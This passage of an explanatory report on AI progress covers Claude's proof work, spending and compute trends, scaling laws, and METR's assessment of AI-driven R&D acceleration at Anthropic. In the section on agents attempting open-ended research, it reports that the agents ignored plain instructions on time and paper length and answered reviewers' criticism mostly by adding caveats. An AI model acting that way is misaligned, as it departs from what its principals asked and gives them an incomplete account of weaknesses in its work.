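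Claude's share of the work is less certain than the proof. Alpöge described months of collaboration and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with a specific choice in the construction and admits he has only a limited grasp of some of the mathematics. Lean can't confirm who had which idea, and Anthropic benefits from a generous account of Claude's role. Even so, a proof that goes beyond its human author's expertise is strong evidence that AI contributed more than clerical help.

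Zvi also reports, in one line, an Anthropic proof that VP is not equal to VNP. This would mean that some polynomials with short definitions can't be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. He mentions no independent check, so the claim deserves less confidence for now than the Riemann proof.

These successes are compatible with a 46% success rate on an afternoon's research work. A mathematician needs only one correct proof, and Lean makes it easy to reject the failures. If each independent attempt had a 1% chance of success, 500 attempts would produce at least one correct proof more than 99% of the time. A company whose staff must spend an hour checking each attempt could not work that way. The published proofs also don't show how many other problems the same models failed to solve. They do show that recent progress extends beyond benchmarks, but they come from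 a field where checking is unusually reliable.

### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a general explanation for the gap between AI's capabilities and its effects. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish four stages: the invention of new methods, the development of useful products, adoption by individuals, and the slower reorganisation of institutions. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and working practices around them. Faster progress in AI models would not speed up the later stages by the same amount.

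The coding studies fit this account well. The company that He and colleagues followed adopted AI quickly, but its review process did not expand as fast. The studies are too short, though, to show whether the delay will last decades or only two or three years. Data on employment and firms' adoption of AI will be a better test than app downloads.

In a reply the same year, Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project argued that AI spreads faster than earlier technologies because people can use it without waiting for their institutions to approve it, and that AI, unlike electric motors, could help with its own development and adoption. More than a billion people use AI every week, which supports the argument about individual adoption. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect the long delays mainly in changes to how institutions work, such as reorganising a hospital, and individual use doesn't show that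 those changes have happened.

AI developers are the hardest case for the normal-technology view. They build the tools, have strong reasons to use them and can reorganise their own work around them. If AI could carry out their research with little human judgement, many of the usual barriers to adoption would disappear.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, describes a direct test of whether agents can do such research. Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the main research questions from two unpublished papers. The papers' authors reviewed the agents' work and firmly rejected both attempts. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon abandoned them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They also stopped with more than half of their budget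 for model use unspent, and responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the results, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents ignored plain instructions about time and paper length, but those faults are probably easier to fix than poor judgement. Repeating the test with newer models would show whether their successes in mathematics carry over to research that no program can check.

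## How money, chips and electricity feed the pace

Developers need computing power to run experiments, train models and answer customers' requests. Most rent much of it from companies that own data centres, paying with revenue and investors' money. A better model attracts more customers, whose payments buy more computing power for the next one. Computing power accounts for most of AI companies' expenses, according to a February 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

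### Revenue and capital spending

Developers' revenue is the least certain part of this loop. Most published figures are run rates, meaning a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. OpenAI's was about $6 billion in 2024 and, according to its finance chief, more than $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. None of these figures comes from audited accounts. A run rate can also far exceed a year's actual sales. If a company's sales grow eightfold over a year, it takes in less than half its December run rate that year.

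By Todd's figures, the frontier companies' combined revenue grew about fifteenfold over 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, equivalent to 81-fold annual growth. Todd thought this pace was unlikely to last because there weren't enough chips to serve so much new demand.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is company spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. It is better documented because listed companies report it every quarter. The table covers Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft. The 2026 plans come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table's first figure is inferred from the same source's comparison of the latest quarter with all of 2024. The 2025 total is a Financial Times count.

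| Year | Combined capex |
|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion |
| 2025 | about $410 billion |
| 2026, as planned in January | at least $640 billion |
| 2026, as planned in July | $720–745 billion |
| 2026, as planned in October | $720–740 billion |

Fitzgerald counts more than $210 billion in spending for the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* cites a Financial Times figure of $207 billion. The difference seems to come mostly from Amazon, for which Fitzgerald includes equipment on finance leases. Some of the spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion that quarter, and the rest includes spending on its retail business.

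According to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, the four companies spent $496.7 billion over the first nine months of the year, almost exactly the cash their operations brought in. Further growth therefore depends increasingly on borrowing and other outside money.

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but neither has given a number. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely for the four together. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion for the largest data-centre operators, which may be a wider group than those four. SpaceX, which also builds AI data centres, plans to raise its spending from $88.1 billion to $278 billion, according to Finance.ua.

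Spending a trillion dollars in 2027 would be a record, but it would also mean slower growth. The four companies' spending rose by 64% in 2025 and is on course to rise by 78% in 2026. A trillion dollars would be only 37% above the midpoint of their 2026 plans.

### From dollars to computing capacity

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Spending and better chips together explain this growth well. Chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, and capex has grown by a factor of 1.64 to 1.78 a year, which together would give yearly growth by a factor of 2.4 to 2.7. This comparison is rough because capex also includes buildings, but it suggests that extra money has contributed somewhat more than better chips.

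Growth was much faster in 2023, at about sixfold a year, when the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, arrives in volume.

These figures are for new chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that total installed capacity was doubling every seven months. If additions keep doubling every nine months, growth in the total will eventually slow to the same pace.

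Large training runs also benefit from having many chips in one place. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. On that trend it would reach the equivalent of six million H100s by January 2028, but the largest site on Epoch AI's list for that date, Meta's Hyperion, is due to have 3.7 million. The largest sites may therefore grow more slowly than before, unless a company is planning a larger one that Epoch AI has not found.

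### Why steady gains need multiplied spending

More compute improves models in a fairly regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that prediction error falls as a power of model size, the amount of training text and training compute. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic scaling law as

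L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L(C) is the error of a model trained with compute C. L∞ is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes. A sets the size of the rest of the error, and α sets how quickly that part falls as compute grows.

The exponent α is small. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compiles measurements in which one fit that includes a floor gives 0.12, while fits without a floor often give about 0.05. Suppose α is 0.12 and the error above the floor starts at 1. Ten times as much compute multiplies this error by 10^(−0.12), leaving 0.76. A hundred times as much leaves 0.58, and a thousand times as much leaves 0.44. Halving the error takes about 320 times the original compute. A developer that wants to cut this error by the same proportion every year must multiply its compute by the same factor every year.

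The law summarises experimental results, so the exponent can change with the method or the scale. A model's performance also depends on how its developer divides compute between model size and training text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers should increase both in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size, on the same compute budget because it trained on four times as much text.

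The data analysis behind one of their three estimates was faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues calculated in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 experiments. Their corrected fit agreed with the other two estimates, so the advice did not change.

Power laws also appear in reinforcement learning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports one for models trained on mathematics problems. A curve fitted to models with up to 32 billion parameters predicted the results of a 72-billion-parameter model.

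Lower prediction error doesn't guarantee a more capable model, so the link to benchmark scores needs separate evidence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family. Each generation used one training recipe, which separates the effect of compute from that of better methods. Capability rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in training compute, which works out to an average of about nine points on the ECI scale. This is good evidence that compute itself raises capability, although it rests on 12 models that predate reasoning models.

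### Multiplying compute by efficiency

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar has improved 49% a year. Together, these imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate.

Methods improve at the same time. Researchers define effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses five times as much compute and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, effective compute grows 15-fold (5 × 3).

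The estimate of three times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures: a guess of about four from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about three based on open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. Some newer estimates are much higher.

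| Source of the efficiency estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Share due to more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | 15 times | 59% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 6 times | 30 times | 47% |
| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, best guess | 10 times | 50 times | 41% |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), median | 16 times | 80 times | 37% |
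| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, weighted average | 60 times | 300 times | 28% |

The last column uses logarithms because capability rises with the logarithm of compute. More compute accounts for between a quarter and three-fifths of the growth, depending on which efficiency estimate is right.

Each estimate is very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a range of 1 to 50 around its central figure of 6. The Epoch AI essay gives 2 to 50 around its best guess of 10 and cites published estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so researchers have few models to work with.

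The figure of 60 covers only catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Later developers can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. Developers at the frontier can't do this because they have no stronger model to copy. Even for catch-up progress, a reader of the *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* post called 60 an overestimate, and the post's own forecast for the following year was about 20, with a range of 2 to 200. Estimates of 3 to 10 are more relevant to the frontier.

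The multiplication is also valid only if better methods help small and large models equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that they don't, by comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. At the scale of 2023 models, the study attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains to this change of design, and most of the rest to Chinchilla's better balance between model size and training text.

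If that is right, much of what looks like new ideas is a few old ideas used with more compute, and efficiency would improve much more slowly if compute stopped growing. But the study extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond its largest experiments, and it doesn't fully account for better data or later stages of training.

The Epoch AI essay argues that much of the efficiency gain comes from better data, produced by filtering text, generating synthetic examples and building tasks for reinforcement learning, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. The last column of the table therefore understates how much of the progress depends on money.

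### Steady compute and faster progress

Spending explains why AI progress is fast better than it explains why it sped up. The record ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, but training compute has grown at about the same rate since 2020, and the growth of chip sales slowed after 2023. Steady growth in compute can sustain the pace of progress but can't increase it. The most likely cause of the speedup is reasoning models, which need much more compute for reinforcement learning and for each answer. Chips bought during the 2023 surge may have supplied that compute a year later.

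The Epoch AI essay says capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4, a 2025 model that used about 5 × 10^26 operations. A developer could have used more without disclosing it, so this is weak evidence that training runs have stopped growing. According to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, based on the stock-market listings of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs use only a minority of developers' research compute. Counting only final runs therefore misses most of the compute used to find better methods.

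Training compute also can't keep growing fivefold a year for long if chip sales grow only 2.5-fold. The largest training run's share of new chips would have to double each year. Starting from 5%, it would reach 100% in a little over four years, although longer runs could delay that point. Epoch AI nevertheless expects the trend to continue until 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that the largest models would then use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as in early 2026.

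### Cheaper tokens and more expensive models

The cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Meanwhile, the cost of training the most advanced models has risen 3.5-fold a year, or 43-fold over three years.

Both figures can be true because the price series tracks a fixed level of ability, while the training series tracks whichever model is currently the best. A given ability gets cheaper as more companies learn to supply it, with smaller models and better chips. A developer that stopped at last year's level could save a lot of money, but its rivals would soon sell the same ability for much less.

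Epoch AI notes that part of the fall in prices comes from competition, so prices can fall faster than costs. Technical gains are still large. In a November 2026 *Data Insights* entry, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Customers' bills can rise even as tokens get cheaper. If the price per token falls tenfold but a customer switches from single answers to an agent that uses 50 times as many tokens, the customer pays five times as much. Google's models process almost 32 billion tokens a minute, four times as many as a year earlier, according to Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Google's cloud revenue has roughly doubled over the same period. Heavier use therefore helps to pay for data centres despite lower token prices, though some cloud revenue comes from AI developers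 spending their investors' money.

### Memory chips, power and grid connections

Companies can buy more computing only if suppliers can deliver it. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor into one unit. Epoch AI found that the supply of memory and packaging limited AI chip production in 2025, while the supply of processors did not.

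The International Energy Agency estimates that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, a rise of 17%. The 2025 total averages about 55 gigawatts and covers services such as email and video as well as AI. AI computing alone draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Data centres' total electricity use has grown much more slowly than AI computing power, partly because newer chips do more calculations per unit of energy and partly because data centres do so much other work.

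National totals can also hide local shortages. A gigawatt data centre that runs constantly uses almost 9 TWh a year, all at one site. The grid operator may first have to build power lines and substations, which can take longer than building the data centre. Some developers install their own gas turbines to avoid the wait. Local opposition and worries about household electricity bills can also delay projects.

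Sources differ on which limit AI will hit first. Epoch AI's evidence points to memory and packaging, but only for 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI expects shortages of energy and high-quality data. Microsoft cut its 2026 capital spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (quoted in Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

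These accounts are compatible, because memory and packaging limit how many chips the world can make, while power and finished buildings determine where and when companies can switch them on. Todd reported in spring 2026 that the rental price of chips had risen by 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. That is a clear sign of shortage, but a shortage of any of these would raise the price, so the increase alone doesn't show which one is short.

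### How long a cut in spending would take to show

The delay depends on what companies cut. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. If a company stopped buying servers, its new buildings would stand partly empty, and the effect on its computing capacity could appear within months. Stopping new construction would take much longer to have an effect, because a gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI. A site cancelled in December 2026 would otherwise have opened around January 2029, and training and testing a model there would have taken more months.

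Companies can't cut all their spending at once either. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in obligations that included leases not yet begun. Alphabet also expects its servers to last about six years, so the total number of chips could keep growing for some time even if annual purchases fell by half.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that if training compute were held constant, better methods would still raise capability by about 7 ECI points a year (with a range of roughly 2 to 12). That is about half the study's overall rate of improvement. The real figure would probably be lower, because some methods help only at larger scale and researchers would have fewer new chips for their experiments.

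## How far AI speeds up its own development

If compute stopped growing, AI would improve only as fast as researchers found better methods. AI models at the leading companies now help researchers find them. Stronger models can help more, so each advance could speed up the next. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that sufficiently capable machines could help design more capable successors.

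### Assisting researchers and replacing them

People call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that some writers use the term whenever a model's abilities help make better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for development that no longer needs people. By the loosest definition, the loop began when programmers at AI companies first used AI to write code. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* defines the term much more strictly, as a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic wrote that it was "not there yet".

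*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that people, AI agents, automated checks and data centres can share the work of improving AI, so the feedback loop doesn't require one AI to rewrite itself. The loop is running only if the improvements from one round make the next round more productive. Heavier use of AI doesn't prove this, because a better tool for one step may leave the other steps as slow as before.

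Whether AI assists researchers or replaces them matters a great deal for speed. An assistant makes each researcher more productive, but the company still needs that person's time to choose experiments and judge the results. If a model could replace the researcher, the company could run thousands of copies, and its supply of chips would set the limit. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them. There were also signs that models would soon contribute more on their own, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

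### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how far AI speeds up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's researchers studied Anthropic's records and interviewed about 15 key employees. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of efficiency and training compute, headcount, staff surveys, and spending on agents. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic turned down a few requests for data.

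METR relied on Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models and did not ask to run them itself. It dated each model from the day most employees could use it (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Three of these models finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's staff were already using them in their work, but someone who followed only public releases would have missed them.

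METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Anthropic had already published two lower estimates of this speedup in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks.

| Estimate | Speed compared with before | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 system card (September 2026) | at least 1.5 times | Anthropic's own judgement |
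| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7 times | without the newest unreleased models |
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) | AECI, with the newest unreleased models |
| METR, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | AECI |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times | benchmark scores |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 times | all the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted |

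The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption matters because only the hardest tasks separate the newest models. The harder those tasks are assumed to be compared with the rest, the larger the advance implied by passing a few more of them. METR found that changing the assumption could give estimates anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

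Most of the METR team, though not all, thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

### A jump or a lasting change

The newest unreleased models help to distinguish a lasting change of pace from a one-off jump. Suppose a company gains 10 points a year, jumps 6 points, and then continues at 10 points a year. In the first six months, including the jump, it gains 11 points, which looks like 2.2 times the old pace. Measured over a year, the ratio falls to 1.6, and over two years to 1.3. If the change of pace were lasting, the ratio would stay high.

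The estimate at Anthropic rose as newer models were added. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card because METR included unreleased models. Zvi makes the same point about the public record. With released models alone, a reader could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up and that nothing else had changed. The later models make that argument much weaker, though a second jump could also explain the higher figure.

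### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It could check this against Anthropic's own records.

Steady growth in compute could not have raised the pace of progress, so compute would have had to grow much faster. Anthropic's models gained 10.9 points a year on Epoch AI's public index for most of 2025, and 1.9 times that pace would be almost 10 more points a year. In the study of Meta's Llama models, a tenfold increase in compute was worth about nine points. If Anthropic's training compute had been growing fivefold a year, like the industry's, it would have had to grow roughly sixtyfold a year to produce the faster pace. The exact figure means little because the Llama models predate reasoning models, but a change anywhere near that size would stand out in a company's records.

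The finding covers only training compute. Agents also need chips to run, so some of what METR credits to AI's help depends on how much computing power Anthropic has.

METR tentatively guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the rise, the other causes alone would have brought it to about 1.2, and the added help from AI would have multiplied that by about 1.6. Models were already helping somewhat before October 2025, so their total contribution would be larger than that.

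The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. Outsiders can check it less than any other part of the assessment. Epoch AI's published scores offer some independent support for the doubling itself, since Anthropic's public models also improved more than twice as fast after November 2025, but the scores can't show why the pace changed.

### What Anthropic removed

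METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Zvi notes that the cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered to those conclusions, but it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

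Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks".

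His argument about other developers is reasonable for details of training methods. It is weaker for information such as how much hiring, compute and AI assistance each contributed to the speed-up, which would tell rivals much less about how to copy it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had commercial reasons to look fast as well as reasons to look safe. METR accepts no payment for its work but depends on AI companies for access and for free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

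METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate there was just under twice as fast, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted by KSL.

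The disagreement has consequences for Anthropic's safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR later went further, writing in a comment quoted by Zvi that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing such risks.

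This was METR's second critical review of the year. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

The risk report and the AECI analysis both produce figures near two, but they also measure different things. The risk report compares research with AI to the same research without it, while the AECI analysis compares Anthropic's recent progress with its own past. A company that doubled its staff could double its past pace with no help from AI. AI could also double a company's pace while the scores kept rising at the old rate, if good ideas had become twice as hard to find.

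### Why 12 times the productivity need not mean 12 times the progress

In October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from informal emoji polls on Slack, a workplace chat service. METR treated them as very weak evidence, and developers in its 2025 trial had thought AI sped them up when it actually slowed them down.

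Even accurate answers would not imply twelvefold progress. Brinsa points out that researchers may still have to wait for a training run however quickly they prepare an experiment, and that the extra experiments may produce nothing useful. A simple formula captures this:

pace of progress = labour^0.3 × other inputs^0.7

Labour here means the effective amount of research work that people get done. If the other inputs, such as data and chips for experiments, stay fixed and labour becomes 12 times as productive, the pace rises by a factor of 12^0.3, or about 2.1. This result depends heavily on the exponent of 0.3, which is an assumption chosen for illustration.

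| Assumed exponent on labour | Pace if staff are 6 times as productive | Pace if staff are 12 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.3 | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.4 times | 3.5 times |
| 1 | 6 times | 12 times |

The match between 2.1 and METR's figure of about two therefore doesn't confirm either the polls or the exponent. METR's estimates imply a factor of 1.6 for AI's added help. To produce that factor, staff would need to have become about five times as productive if the exponent is 0.3, but only about two and a half times as productive if it is 0.5.

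The formula also assumes that extra labour always helps at least a little. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested how well research labour and compute can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of a production formula, with opposite results. In one, labour and compute were good substitutes, so a company short of chips could make up for it with more or better researchers. In the other, which accounted for how large frontier experiments had become, each was of little use without the other. If labour and compute were as hard to substitute for each other as Demirer and colleagues estimated AI and human effort to be in software, twelvefold labour would raise the pace by only about 26%.

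### Counting code and the work that Claude leads

Anthropic's own measures of automation have moved much further than its benchmark scores. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared software) in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Benzinga reported that by August, Anthropic was describing Claude's share only as a "large majority".

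The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of speed. If Claude writes 80% of a company's code, the company produces five times as much as before if people still write as much as they did, but no more than before if they write only a fifth as much. The volume of code is a better measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024.

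Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original time-horizon study, accepts that the eightfold increase in code did not increase research eightfold, since coding is only part of the job (Kwa, 2026). But if a line of code is still as useful and concise as before, then in every model he tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He presents this as his own opinion and says others at METR disagree.

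A formula like the one above shows why his result is plausible and how it could be wrong. If code has an exponent of one-third in a researcher's output, eight times the code doubles the output, because 8^(1/3) is 2. But if AI-written code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the useful increase is fourfold, and output rises 1.6 times. The company's progress would speed up less than its researchers' output. With an exponent of 0.3 on labour, doubling each researcher's output raises the pace of progress by 23%, far less than METR measured.

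In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role, so errors in those ratings would affect the estimate.

Even if the 26% is right, it can't account for a doubled pace by itself. Suppose Claude's share of the work would have taken 26% of staff time and now takes none. Staff could then spend all their hours on the remaining 74% and get through 1.35 times as much work. In practice, they also spend time supervising Claude. Most of any larger gain would have to come from the work that people still lead with Claude's help, which fits what staff told METR about assistance.

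The trend is hard to extend because two data points aren't enough to determine the shape of a curve. A straight line through them reaches about half of the work by February 2027. An S-shaped curve, which often describes how a technology spreads, passes 90% by then. Todd, in a post that Zvi quotes, extrapolates from the data that Claude will be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027. The remaining work is probably also harder to automate, since a company is likely to start with the easiest tasks.

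### Other reasons for Anthropic's faster pace

One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. With an exponent of 0.3 on labour, a company would have to increase its research staff tenfold to double the pace through hiring alone. But a company whose revenue is growing tenfold a year can pay for more researchers, chips for experiments and data at once. If it doubled all three, the pace would double under the same formula without any help from AI.

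Hiring and experiments are the most serious rival explanation, because they could have sped up progress even if training compute didn't grow faster. METR had data on headcount and on which staff were responsible for which advances, and it still attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These low expectations make the finding slightly more credible, because it is less likely to reflect wishful thinking. But outsiders would need the redacted figures to weigh hiring and experiments against AI assistance for themselves.

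A slow starting point could also exaggerate the ratio. METR's executive summary, which uncutnews.ch reprints in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, says one reason the estimate might be too high is that Anthropic may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. For most of 2025, the record on Epoch AI's public index rose by 13.9 points a year, while Anthropic's models gained 10.9. A speed 1.9 times Anthropic's old pace is only 1.5 times the record's pace, which is close to the 1.4 that METR obtained when it included other companies' models. Catching up could therefore account for a good part of the measured acceleration, but not all of it.

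Training aimed at tests is harder to measure. The AECI favours tasks whose results are easy to verify. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caution that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not extend to "messy" ones. If so, scores could rise twice as fast while models got better at choosing research directions only at the old rate. Models' poor results on METR's November judgement tasks lend some support to this caution.

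METR also lists reasons the estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, which a one-year average would hide. The AECI has also sometimes grown more slowly than models' effects on real work. Because of these possibilities, METR's range still includes a threefold acceleration, but more public evidence supports a figure below two.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

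A feedback loop can speed up progress for a while and then stop doing so. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats AI development as a loop in which better models make researchers more productive, so they find better methods faster, and those methods produce better models. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The strength of the whole loop is the product of its elasticities.

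In a simple version with a single loop, suppose an advance makes models 10% better. If the product is 0.5, the first pass through the loop adds another 5%, the next adds 2.5%, and the gains eventually total 20%. If the product is 0.9, they total 100%, which would feel like a dramatic acceleration but would still end. Above 1, each pass adds more than the last, and the acceleration sustains itself until something else in the process limits it.

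One weak link can therefore hold back the whole loop. If models become much better at coding but coding barely affects how fast researchers find good methods, the product stays small. Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow abilities from broad ones. A company could get very good at raising its models' scores on AI research benchmarks without making them better at most other valuable work. The loop would then speed up as measured by those benchmarks, with little effect on the wider economy.

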